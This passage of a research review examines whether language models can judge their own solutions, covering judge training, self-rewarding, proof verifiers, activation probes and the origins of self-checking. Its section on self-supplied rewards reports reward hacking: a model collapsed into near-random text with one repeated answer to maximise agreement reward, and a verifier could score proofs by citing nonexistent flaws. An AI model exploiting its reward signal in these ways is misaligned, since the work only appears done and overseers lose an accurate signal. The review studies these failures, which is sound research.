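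That doesn't fully explain the result, because solve training should then improve judging just as reliably, and it made the 3B model a worse judge. Chen and colleagues think judge training teaches a model to notice errors in its own reasoning. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 add mistakes to the opening steps of the untrained 7B model's solutions to 1,545 problems, then had models continue from those steps. The judge-trained model reached the right answer considerably more often than the untrained and solve-trained ones. It may have recognised the mistakes, or become better at ignoring the earlier steps and solving the problem afresh.

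*JudgeRLVR* (2026) found a similar effect in a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, by training it first to judge and then to solve. The model became more accurate on mathematics, and its solutions became about 42% shorter, with fewer words that signal a change of course. Its writing style had already shifted during the judging stage, when its text became less predictable to the original model. Some of the benefit may therefore come from writing more directly, which could help even a model that had learned nothing new about errors.

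Combining the two kinds of training brought modest gains. When Chen and colleagues alternated between them, average solving accuracy was 2.5 points higher than with solve training alone for the 1.5B model, 0.9 for the 3B and 1.4 for the 7B. For the 3B model, judge training alone did just as well.

The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar method in a 560-billion-parameter model built by the Chinese company Meituan, where several of Chen's co-authors work. When the model stops getting better at solving problems, training switches temporarily to having it judge its own attempts, with an emphasis on difficult cases. The developers weight each verdict according to the quality of the attempt so that the model can't profit from easy shortcuts. They say the method sped up training and improved solving, but give no figures for the effect. They also call verification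 easier than solving and report that it usually earns higher rewards, but guessing may account for the difference.

### When the model supplies its own reward

Chen and colleagues still needed an answer key to mark the solutions when they trained a model to judge them. Without a key, the model has to supply the reward itself, and when it misjudges a solution, it learns the wrong thing.

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by having it write 32 answers to each problem and rewarding those that matched the majority. If 20 answers give the same wrong value and 12 give the correct one, this training makes the wrong value more likely. But the majority was right often enough for training to help. With each of three training sets, accuracy on new competition problems roughly doubled at its peak. With two of them, the peak matched what training with true answers achieved.

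On the third and harder set, DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of the level that training with true answers eventually reached, and then collapsed. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Its reward jumped just as its accuracy fell, because 32 identical answers always agree. The same thing happened on MATH, an easier set, when training went through the problems more than twice.

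Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to prevent or delay the collapse. They could stop training at the peak, which they could locate with a labelled sample of 1% of the problems, train only on the easiest third of the problems, or take the majority answers from the original model and keep them fixed. The original model's majority answers are sometimes wrong, but the model in training can't change them. Keeping the answers fixed made training stable and gave about the same accuracy, so letting the judge change along with the solver had contributed to the risk of collapse and brought little benefit.

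A verifier's accuracy on existing answers doesn't determine how useful it will be as a source of reward. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) distinguishes random verifier errors from systematic ones, which a model can learn to trigger. It cites earlier work in which language-model verifiers were more accurate on a fixed dataset but easier to exploit in training, and the models trained with them ended up worse.

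Qi and colleagues had Gemma 3 models read and judge their own solutions to logic puzzles, whereas a majority vote compares only the answers. The solver has to work out from people's statements which of them are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie. Puzzles with more people are harder. Each model judged every solution several times. Qi and colleagues kept the solutions on which enough of its verdicts agreed, then used DPO to train the model to prefer those it had accepted over those it had rejected.

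One round of self-training on small puzzles, using the 4B model's own verdicts in place of true labels, raised its average accuracy from 31.0% to 40.7%. The same round with true labels raised it to 46.6%. After a second round on harder puzzles, accuracy was 44.8% with self-training and 53.3% with true labels. Qi and colleagues report a remaining gap of 8 to 13 points, but the upper figure compares one round of self-training with two rounds of training that ended with true labels. With equal numbers of rounds, the gap was about 6 points after one and 8.5 after two. The model also reached 53.3% when only the second round used true labels, so its own verdicts were evidently good enough for the easier first round.

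The 4B model also judged solutions to its training puzzles more accurately after the first round, although that round trained it only to prefer some solutions over others. Its solving and judging improved together, as they did in Chen and colleagues' 7B model. The improvement in judging may be limited to familiar puzzles.

How well a model could train on its own verdicts depended on its size. The 1B model improved from 7.8% to 8.4% at best with its own verdicts, but reached 12.5% with true labels. It could learn from correct labels but not produce them, so its judging limited its improvement. The 12B model reached 52.8% when it wrote feedback on its solutions and revised them before training, close to the 53.6% it reached with true labels.

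### A model of how the gap closes

In such experiments, the gains usually shrink from round to round. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun et al.) describes this with a pair of equations. In the paper's experiments, a model writes 16 answers to each problem and scores them. It discards the low-scoring answers and, from the rest, keeps the one to which it assigns the highest probability, averaged over the answer's length. The model then trains on the answers it kept.

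The uncertainty of an answer is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. Let U_s be the average uncertainty of the model's ordinary answers and U_v that of the answers it keeps, which Sun and colleagues treat as the solver's and the verifier's performance. Lower values are supposed to mean better performance. The gap is G = U_s − U_v, and in the simplest version both quantities fall at rates proportional to it:

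dU_s/dt = −αkG and dU_v/dt = −βkG, with α > β.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

dG/dt = −(α − β)kG, so G(t) = G(0)·e^(−(α−β)kt).

The gap closes exponentially. Each time it shrinks by α − β, the solver's uncertainty falls by α. By the time the gap has closed completely, the solver has therefore reached

U_s(∞) = U_s(0) − αG(0)/(α − β).

If a solver starts at 10 and a verifier at 6, with αk = 0.3 and βk = 0.1 per pass through the data, the gap of 4 halves about every three and a half passes. After five passes the solver is at 6.2 and the verifier at 4.7, and after ten they are at 4.8 and 4.3. Both approach 4 and can't go below it. The full equations allow progress to stop before the gap closes. If it stops when the gap is 1, the solver ends at 5.5 and the verifier at 4.5.

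The limit in the paper agrees with this derivation, although the proof reverses the sign of the initial gap at one point. For each unit increase in the initial gap, the solver's limit falls by β/(α − β) in the paper's main text and by α/(α − β) in its proof. Both values are correct, depending on which starting value changes. If the verifier in the example starts at 5 instead of 6, the solver's limit falls by 1.5, which is α/(α − β). If the solver starts at 11 instead of 10, its limit falls by 0.5, which is β/(α − β). The second result is hard to believe because it means that a worse solver paired with the same verifier would end up better.

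Sun and colleagues assume that the solver improves faster than the verifier. The gap would never close if the two improved equally fast, and it would grow if the verifier improved faster, so their equations aren't evidence that solving catches up with judging. Exponential curves fit the measured uncertainties closely over ten passes, but many other curves that level off might fit about as well. Part of the verifier's lead also comes from the procedure itself, which selects answers that the model already considers probable.

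Accuracy usually rose as uncertainty fell, but there were exceptions. When Phi-3.5-mini and Phi-3-mini trained on MATH with true-or-false verdicts, their accuracy eventually declined while their uncertainty kept falling. This resembled a milder version of the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw. With the same kind of verdict on GSM8K, the answers that Llama-3.2-3B kept became less accurate than its ordinary ones after eight passes.

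The equations suggest that a better verifier would raise the limit. Sun and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the kept answers with answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3. On MATH, this raised the final accuracy of Phi-4-mini by 1.2 points and that of Llama-3.2-3B by 3.4. On GSM8K, where both models came close to DeepSeek-V3's accuracy by training on their own answers, it made almost no difference to Phi-4-mini and lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy by 0.8 points. The timing of the outside answers mattered much less than whether they were better than the model's own.

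### A separate verifier for proofs

A program can't grade a mathematical proof written in ordinary language by comparing its last line with an answer key. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report that models trained on final answers often write invalid proofs and accept flawed ones, even when the flaws are obvious. They conclude that this training doesn't naturally teach a model to check proofs, and they trained a verifier to do it.

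A model wrote proofs for 17,503 competition problems, and mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs. They gave 1 to a complete proof, 0.5 to a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one. The verifier learned by reinforcement to list a proof's flaws and then score it, and its reward was higher the closer its score came to the mathematicians'.

The verifier could earn this reward in full by giving 0 to a proof that deserved it, even if the flaw it cited didn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore had mathematicians grade the verifier's analyses as well, trained a second model to judge whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by this model's grade. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. So two verifiers can score proofs equally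 accurately even if one gives worse reasons. The second model supplied both the training signal and the quality ratings, which makes the size of the improvement less certain.

They trained a generator to write proofs, using this verifier as the source of reward. When asked to write and assess a proof in the same response, the generator tended to declare the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. It could repair flaws that the verifier pointed out, so its weakness was in finding them, as in the experiments of Tyen and colleagues.

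Shao and colleagues then changed the reward so that 76% of it depended on the proof and 24% on the generator's assessment of that proof, which had to include an accurate score and a sound analysis. A worthless proof rated as perfect gets a reward of 0, while a worthless proof with an accurate assessment gets 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate assessment gets 1. After this training, the generator's own scores were useful for choosing among its proofs. It attempted problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist 32 times each, and the verifier scored the proofs it rated highest clearly above average. Some agreement is expected, because the generator was trained to assess proofs using the same verifier.

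Mathematicians' grades of the system's best proofs on competition problems provide stronger evidence. The final model wrote 64 proofs for each problem, judged each proof 64 times, and revised the most promising for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. On problems it failed to solve, it could usually identify the real flaws in its proofs.

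As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training examples. Shao and colleagues ran the verifier many times on each new proof and had other runs confirm or dismiss the flaws it reported. They found that confirming a flaw was easier than discovering one, as Christiano had argued in his exchange with Wentworth. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human scoring entirely, and its labels agreed well with experts' judgments in spot checks.

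In each round, the developers trained the verifier first and then started the generator from the verifier's weights. The model therefore learned to judge proofs before its main training in writing them, but only because the developers chose that order and paid experts to provide the first verdicts. They didn't report a run in the opposite order, so it's unclear how much the order contributed.

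## Whether a verdict is present inside the model before it is expressed

Prompted tests can miss an evaluator inside a model if its verdicts don't show in the model's answers. An internal search could still use those verdicts. Researchers look for them in the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next.

### What a probe can show

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from a model's activations. To build one for correctness, researchers run the model on many candidates, record the activations at one position, such as the last token, and label each candidate right or wrong. If h is the list of recorded numbers, a linear probe estimates

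probability that the candidate is correct = σ(w·h + b),

where σ is the function that Swamy and colleagues' preference model used. The list w holds one weight for each number in h, which makes 3,584 weights for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The researchers fit w and b on some candidates and test them on others, leaving the model itself unchanged. They usually report the AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random correct candidate above a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5.

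A high AUROC shows that the activations carry information about correctness, but the model may not use it. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) cites two studies in which probes found features that the model did not use for its task. The probe may also compute the verdict itself. Suppose a model reads "7 + 8 = 16" and records the three numbers without comparing them. A large probe could learn from labelled sums to add the first two and compare the result with the third. A linear probe is much less able to do this.

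One safeguard is to train a second probe on shuffled labels and see how much better the real one does. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did this for probes that predicted whether inserting a given hidden state would rescue an answer. The real probes' AUROC was higher than that of the shuffled-label probes by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

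### Early evidence from Anthropic's base models

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied four base models from Anthropic, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Each model answered a question, then was shown its answer in a new prompt and asked whether it was true or false. P(True) is the probability the model gave to "true". Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed near 50% for most answers. Adding examples mainly brought P(True) into line with how often the answers were right, and did less to improve how well it separated right answers from wrong ones. Much of the ability to separate them was therefore already present without the examples.

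Keeping only answers with P(True) above 50% raised accuracy, and the gain was larger for larger models. Kadavath and colleagues took this as a sign that verification improves faster than generation, but the gain could also grow if the verifier multiplied the odds of a correct answer by the same factor at every model size. Tripling the odds, for example, raises accuracy by 15 points for a weak generator (from 10% to 25%) and by 27 points for a stronger one (from 40% to 67%). However, models of every size found larger models' answers harder to judge, so a larger model would have to be a better verifier to achieve the same factor on its own answers.

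They also trained each model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. The model answered every training question 30 times, and an added output layer learned to predict the share of those answers that were correct. The table gives the 52B model's AUROC after training on trivia only and after training on the first four tasks together.

| Test | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
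|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Completing a story | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| GSM8K (never trained on) | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The model's ability to predict its chance of success, learned from trivia, transferred well to arithmetic but poorly to stories. Transfer generally improved with model size. The predictions also responded to new information. For an obscure question about a rodeo hall of fame, the predicted chance of success rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included an article containing the answer.

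### Answers a model ranks first but never writes

A prediction about a question can't be used to choose between two answers to it. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested that choice directly, using instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. About 1,700 questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, an artist's record label or a book's author. Each model wrote 1,000 answers to every question, and another model graded them. If the reference answer wasn't among them, the researchers added it. They then paired every right answer to a question with every wrong one and counted how often the right one scored higher.

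They compared three scores based on the model's output with one from a linear probe on its activations. The output scores were the probability of writing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True). One question asked who makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Gemma's scores were as follows:

| Answer | Right or wrong | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
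|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | right | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | right | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | wrong | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | wrong | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | wrong | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | wrong | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranked every pair correctly, but it gave even the best answer less than a 50% chance of being right. A search that kept the top-scoring answer would succeed here, while a filter with a 50% threshold would reject all six answers.

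The probe beat the best output score for every model and every type of question. Its average relative advantage was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was always the best output score, so the models could often confirm answers that they were unlikely to write. Better prompts might remove part of the probe's advantage. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) improved on short answers when the prompt included several of the model's other samples, but Gekhman and colleagues didn't test that version.

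On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model hadn't written it once in 1,000 attempts. On 7.2% of the questions, it did so when no correct answer had appeared in any wording and the reference answer had a probability below 1%. The probe had learned from correct answers that the models produced, so nothing in its training favoured answers they didn't produce. The result resembles the stage at which Davidson and colleagues' models recognised facts they couldn't state.

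Using the probe to choose answers improved accuracy only a little. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time on average. Picking the most probable of the 1,000 samples gave 22.3%, and picking the one the probe scored highest gave 23.7%. The samples included a right answer for 44.3% of questions, and the probe picked a right answer for little more than half of those. Adding the reference answer to the samples raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0%, which shows that the generator's failure to produce right answers had also limited the result.

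### How much of the verdict already reaches the output

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, traced a verdict from the middle of the network to the final word. They asked Qwen3 models to answer YES or NO on whether a proposed conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the others differed from a valid one by a single edit. The 0.6-billion-parameter model answered YES every time, but a probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96 on forms of argument that the probe hadn't trained on.

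Most of that information also reached the output. Just before it answers, the model computes a score for YES and a score for NO, and it answers YES if the YES score is higher. The YES score was higher for all 1,200 conclusions, but the difference tended to be larger for the valid ones. Raising the threshold for a YES answer from a difference of zero to about 2.9 increased accuracy from 50% to 81%. Villuri and colleagues also reached 81% without labels by using the median difference as the threshold, knowing only that half of the conclusions were valid. Four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect, mostly by shifting the differences until they were centred on zero.

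| Qwen3 model | Accuracy choosing YES or NO | AUROC of the score difference | AUROC of the probe | Accuracy with a fitted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 | 81.0% |
| 4B | 92.3% | 0.979 | 0.989 | 92.7% |
| 8B | 94.3% | 0.980 | 0.989 | 94.2% |

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the model's output but is missed because the threshold is badly placed. This explains their own case well, and it may explain why Qwen-2 0.5B gained more when Song and colleagues ranked its answers by word probabilities than when they had it write out its judgments. It can't explain Gekhman and colleagues' result, because they compared answers to the same question, and moving a threshold doesn't change which answer scores higher.

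The probe also picked up cues other than logic. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still reached 0.82, because many of the altered conclusions sounded implausible by themselves. Where the edit only swapped the roles of two things in the sentence, the scores were 0.92 with the premises and 0.59 without. A plausibility score could help a search discard implausible candidates, but it wouldn't check a derivation.

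A second task removed plausibility as a cue. In it, an ant makes several moves on a grid, and the model has to judge whether a statement of its final position is true. Every wrong position was the true endpoint of another path. With two or three moves, a probe on the 0.6B model reached 0.70 and the score difference reached 0.59. With four to six moves, they reached only 0.58 and 0.54. Judging an endpoint takes much the same work as finding it, so it makes sense that the verdict almost disappeared on paths too long for the model to follow.

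### Verdicts in the middle of reasoning

Reasoning models often reach an answer, re-examine it and try again, so one response can contain several candidate answers. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six such models. They split each response at words like "wait" and "alternatively" and had another model judge whether the intermediate answer in each part was correct. They then trained a probe to predict that judgment from the activations at the end of the part. Many of the best probes were linear. The probes' AUROC was generally above 0.7, and it exceeded 0.9 for a 32B model on AIME problems.

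They then used the probe to decide when to stop the model's reasoning. On MATH problems, an 8B model was right 88.6% of the time when it reasoned to the end. Stopping at the first answer that the probe rated at least 85% likely to be correct cut token use by about 24% and left accuracy at 88.2%. A 90% threshold cut token use by 19% without lowering accuracy. Zhang and colleagues infer that the models encode whether an answer is correct but don't fully use this information.

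The saving is weaker evidence than it seems that the model has a verdict on each answer. A probe that only detected easy problems would also save tokens with little loss of accuracy, by stopping the model at its first answer to easy problems and letting it continue on hard ones.

The probe could also predict whether the next answer would be right before the model had written it. Its accuracy was 65% a tenth of the way through a part, 69% halfway and 79% at its best. About 77% of the intermediate answers in this dataset were correct, so always predicting success would score nearly as well as the probe's best result. The upward trend still suggests that activations carry some information about unfinished work, though much less than they carry at the end. An evaluator of partial candidates would need such information.

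Probes worked much worse on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a similar model without long reasoning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on long reasoning strengthened the signal. But the Instruct model gave one answer per problem, so its probe had at most 1,000 training examples, while the reasoning model's had over 6,000.

### Correctness, difficulty or confidence

A probe can predict success just by detecting that a question is easy. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a test that mixes easy questions with questions about events after the model's training data ends. A classifier can predict success on such a test just by detecting whether a question mentions 2025. The paper therefore compares each probe with a classifier that uses only features of the question, such as its year, subject and length.

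Kadavath and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a model's own knowledge from that of question difficulty by comparing two 12B models with different pretraining data. On questions that only model A could answer, A's average prediction of its own success was 46%, compared with 41% on questions that only B could answer. B's average was 48% on the questions only B could answer and 41% on those only A could answer. The predictions were therefore partly specific to each model, but the difference was only about six points.

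*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) reviews later reports that activations predict whether reasoning will succeed, and finds that most don't control for the difficulty of the problem. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) did control for it. With that control, activations from early in the reasoning added little to predictions across different questions, but they still helped to separate right from wrong answers to the same question. A search needs this second ability, and Gekhman and colleagues' pairs also test it, so difficulty can't explain their result.

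Length can be as misleading as difficulty. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) trained two kinds of probe to find where a solution goes wrong. In one test that pooled many solutions, both did worse than a rule based on length in all 20 runs. When models wrote the conclusions themselves, Villuri and colleagues found that ten features of the visible text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes, because many wrong answers were fragments.

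Confidence is harder to rule out, since a model that is confident for good reasons will usually be right. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes an experiment by Kumaran in which a model's stated confidence was better at predicting whether the model would later stand by its answer than whether the answer was correct. The probabilities of the answer's tokens, after adjustment, tracked correctness. So the signal that governs how a model behaves after answering may differ from the one that best separates right answers from wrong ones.

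If a network had one general evaluator, a probe trained on one subject should also work on another. The next table gives the AUROC of Zhang and colleagues' probes on the 8B reasoning model, broken down by training problems and test problems.

| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Logic questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Logic questions | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

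Probes trained on mathematics did badly on logic, but so did the probe trained on logic, which judged all three sets of mathematics problems better than it judged logic problems. Part of the apparent failure to transfer is therefore due to a weak signal in logic. The probabilities did transfer badly, however. On AIME, the logic probe's estimates were off by 31 points on average, which matters for a rule that stops at a fixed threshold.

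Transfer between more distant tasks is often worse. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) cites work by Levinstein and Herrmann in which probes trained on plain statements failed on negated ones. It also cites work by Orgad and colleagues in which the directions that separated true from false were almost unrelated across tasks. The paper proposes that models contain some directions that separate true from false in every domain and others that do so in only one. A search within one domain could use an evaluator that works only there, but its success wouldn't imply that the model could evaluate candidates in other domains.

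### Switching a verdict off

Researchers can test whether a model uses a signal by removing the signal and seeing what fails. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, using Qwen2.5-3B after reinforcement learning on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Asked to make 28 from 20, 14 and 40, the model writes 40 + 14 − 20, writes that 34 is not 28, and eventually marks 40 × 14 ÷ 20 as working. Training had made its output so regular that the researchers could locate the exact token before each verdict.

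At that point, probes in most layers predicted the coming verdict with over 90% accuracy. Adding the probe's direction to the activations could make the model report a solution it hadn't found, or reject one it had. Lee and colleagues then looked for the parts of the model that produced the signal. Attention heads bring information from earlier positions to the current one. When the model reached a correct result, 33 of its 576 heads directed at least a tenth of their attention to the target number in the prompt.

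They switched off these 33 heads on 300 problems that the model had solved and confirmed. The model almost always failed to accept its correct solutions and kept trying combinations indefinitely. Switching off just three heads in the same layer had nearly the same effect. By contrast, disabling weights in later layers that promote words such as "success" made the model less certain but usually didn't change its verdict. The signal from the heads was therefore necessary for the search to stop when it should.

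The check is simple because the model has already worked out the result and only has to compare it with a number in the prompt. Lee and colleagues don't claim to have found the whole mechanism, since other ways of choosing heads gave different sets that also disabled the check. In a general 14B reasoning model, the same kind of intervention usually only delayed the correct verdict, as the model first rejected the solution and then corrected itself.

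A signal can also be readable without being useful for writing better answers. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) studied six diffusion language models, which write code by repeatedly filling in masked text. Probes distinguished programs that passed their tests from ones that failed, but not consistently better than the models' own confidence did. Pushing the activations towards "correct" didn't reliably improve the code, while pushing them the other way made it worse.

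### Base models and training checkpoints

Lee and colleagues also tested the base model from which the Countdown model was trained, with five worked puzzles in the prompt. Switching off the corresponding 33 heads again stopped or delayed its acceptance of correct solutions, but switching off the three had a weaker effect. They suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened and concentrated a check that pretraining had already produced. Villuri and colleagues' results are consistent with this. The base version of their 0.6B model, before instruction tuning, already had a score difference with an AUROC of 0.91, and it too answered YES almost every time.

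The broadest evidence from base models concerns facts and comes from *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026), which trained probes on 20 base models using up to a million labelled examples. In one task, the probes had to separate true statements from false ones that differed only in the answer, such as whether a man had served in the United States Army or the Marine Corps. For the Qwen2.5 family, the AUROC rose from 0.82 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.94 at 72 billion. Each doubling in model size cut the gap to a perfect score by about 14%.

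Probes on larger models also needed far fewer labels. The probe on the 0.5B model took about 8,200 labels to get halfway from guessing to its best score, while the one on the 72B model took about 240. With those 240 labels, the 72B model's probe had an AUROC of roughly 0.72 on statements it hadn't seen. A probe can't learn who served in which branch of the armed forces from 240 examples, so the knowledge must come from the model. All of these models were fully trained, though, so the results don't show when during training that knowledge appeared.

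*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed one model, the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, through pretraining. On each trial, the model had to pick the right candidate out of six. Between the checkpoints compared, the model made fewer errors overall, but the number of errors on which a probe still identified the right candidate rose from 75 to 225. What the probe could read therefore improved in ways the model's answers didn't yet reflect. However, the probe read information the model had to track within a prompt, not a verdict on a proposed solution, and the researchers chose the probe's layer separately at each checkpoint.

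## Whether a checker was there when models began to search

Some trained models try a solution, reject it and try another without being programmed to. If search helps only networks that can already tell better solutions from worse ones, these models should have had some ability to check solutions when they began to search.

The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, with rewards for accuracy and format. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), DeepSeek reported an "aha moment" during training, when the model began to reconsider what it had already written. Such reconsiderations often begin with "wait" or "alternatively".

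### Two models learning the same puzzle

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compares two base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, after identical reinforcement learning on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. Both started with similarly low scores. Around step 30 of 250, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

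Gandhi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label four behaviours in the models' responses: verification (checking a result), backtracking (abandoning an approach that fails), setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama, which showed little of them at any stage. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters showed more of them than the small one but still rarely backtracked.

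Qwen's checking also changed during training. At first the model wrote comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another without comment and stopped at the right one. Stopping at the right combination requires a check, so a count of written verdicts would miss this later checking.

To test whether these starting behaviours caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on a small set of Countdown solutions before reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the solutions to display chosen behaviours. When the examples included backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen had. Two control sets, one with empty reasoning and one with meaningless filler of the same length, left Llama at 30% to 35%, so longer responses alone didn't help. During reinforcement learning, a model primed with all four behaviours came to use verification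 and backtracking more often and the other two less often.

Priming with solutions that reached wrong answers worked just as well as priming with correct ones. The accuracy of the checks may still have mattered, because a failed attempt can contain correct verdicts. If a model that has to make 32 writes "30 + 25 − 3 = 52, too high" and never finds the solution, it has still compared 52 with 32 correctly. The examples may have taught Llama to make such comparisons, or only to act on comparisons it could already make. Gandhi and colleagues counted how often the models checked, which doesn't show how often their verdicts were right.

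The evidence that checking came before searching is better for Qwen. The attention heads that Lee and colleagues switched off already mattered in the same base model, at least when the prompt contained worked puzzles.

Ordinary text may supply these habits, but it contains few examples of them. Gandhi and colleagues searched 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web pages and found that verification and backtracking were infrequent. They then built two training sets of 8.3 million tokens, one rich in the four behaviours and one with almost none, and had a model rewrite both in the same format. Llama matched Qwen's improvement in reinforcement learning after further pretraining on the rich set, but improved little after pretraining on the other.

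### Correcting planted errors during pretraining

Researchers at Essential AI looked for the beginnings of this ability in 40 checkpoints of the open OLMo-2 models, which have 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters (*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, 2025). They planted small errors that led to a wrong answer in correct solutions to questions on mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge. They then gave each checkpoint the question, the faulty solution and the word "Wait,", and counted the error as corrected if the model went on to give the right answer. Another model noted whether the response pointed out an error.

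As early as 38 billion tokens into pretraining, about 1% of the total, the 7B model wrote that 42.6 wasn't a whole number and started again. After 198 billion tokens, it wrote, "Wait, we forgot the cow!" The model corrected at least one error in 231 of the 240 combinations of six question sets and 40 checkpoints. This is weak evidence, since some sets contained thousands of questions. It is more informative that accuracy rose with the logarithm of pretraining compute on all six sets, with an average correlation of 0.76.

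Models found their own errors harder to correct. For this test the researchers kept only questions that every checkpoint of a given size had answered wrongly, and the models corrected at least one error in 154 of the 240 combinations. In one coding task, where models had to work out which input would produce a given output, they began to point out their own errors much earlier than they learned to fix them. This could mean that they learned to judge solutions before producing them, but a model that had merely learned to follow "Wait," with an admission of error would have produced the same result, because every answer in the set was wrong.

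Essential AI also tried leaving out the trigger and replacing it with "Wait, I made a mistake". Accuracy with the plain "Wait," turned out to be a mixture of the other two results:

accuracy = e × (accuracy when told of the mistake) + (1 − e) × (accuracy with no trigger),

where e is the share of responses that point out an error, and the last term counts only correct answers that don't mention one. If e is 40% and the two accuracies are 50% and 20%, the result is 32%. Once a model had written that there was an error, it did as well as if the prompt had told it so. In this sense the written verdict was useful, though false alarms could do no harm when every solution was wrong.

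Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, tested a later model, OLMo-3 7B, on correct solutions as well as flawed ones. They gave it the opening steps of a solution, either correct or with one planted arithmetic error, and recorded whether it wrote "wait" in the next two sentences. The last column of the table counts "wait" as a judgment that something is wrong.

| OLMo-3 7B | "Wait" after an error | "Wait" after correct steps | Balanced accuracy |
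|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% | 64% |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% | 74% |

The base model could already tell faulty steps from correct ones to some extent. Reinforcement learning made it much more likely to react to an error and slightly more likely to raise a false alarm. But the base model's training data included reasoning written by other models, so the result doesn't show that ordinary text alone can produce this ability.

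### Where "wait" comes from and what it changes

DeepSeek's "aha moment" also had precursors. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero, on 500 mathematics problems. The base model already wrote "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem". R1-Zero wrote such passages more often, but the responses that contained them weren't necessarily more accurate.

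Kou and colleagues traced the word "wait" through the training of many open models. In OLMo-3, it appeared at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens during pretraining. The rate rose to 4.03 after mid-training, a later stage whose data included written reasoning. The word stayed nearly absent in 17 of 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from base models without it, although accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points. A model can therefore improve substantially without this visible sign of checking.

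Reinforcement learning also doesn't preserve the word "Wait" just because a model has been trained to use it. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 512 correct solutions whose sentences began with "Wait". After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model had stopped using the word, and its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. Gandhi and colleagues' primed models kept checking their attempts, presumably because comparing an attempt with the target helps in Countdown, while adding a word to the start of a sentence doesn't.

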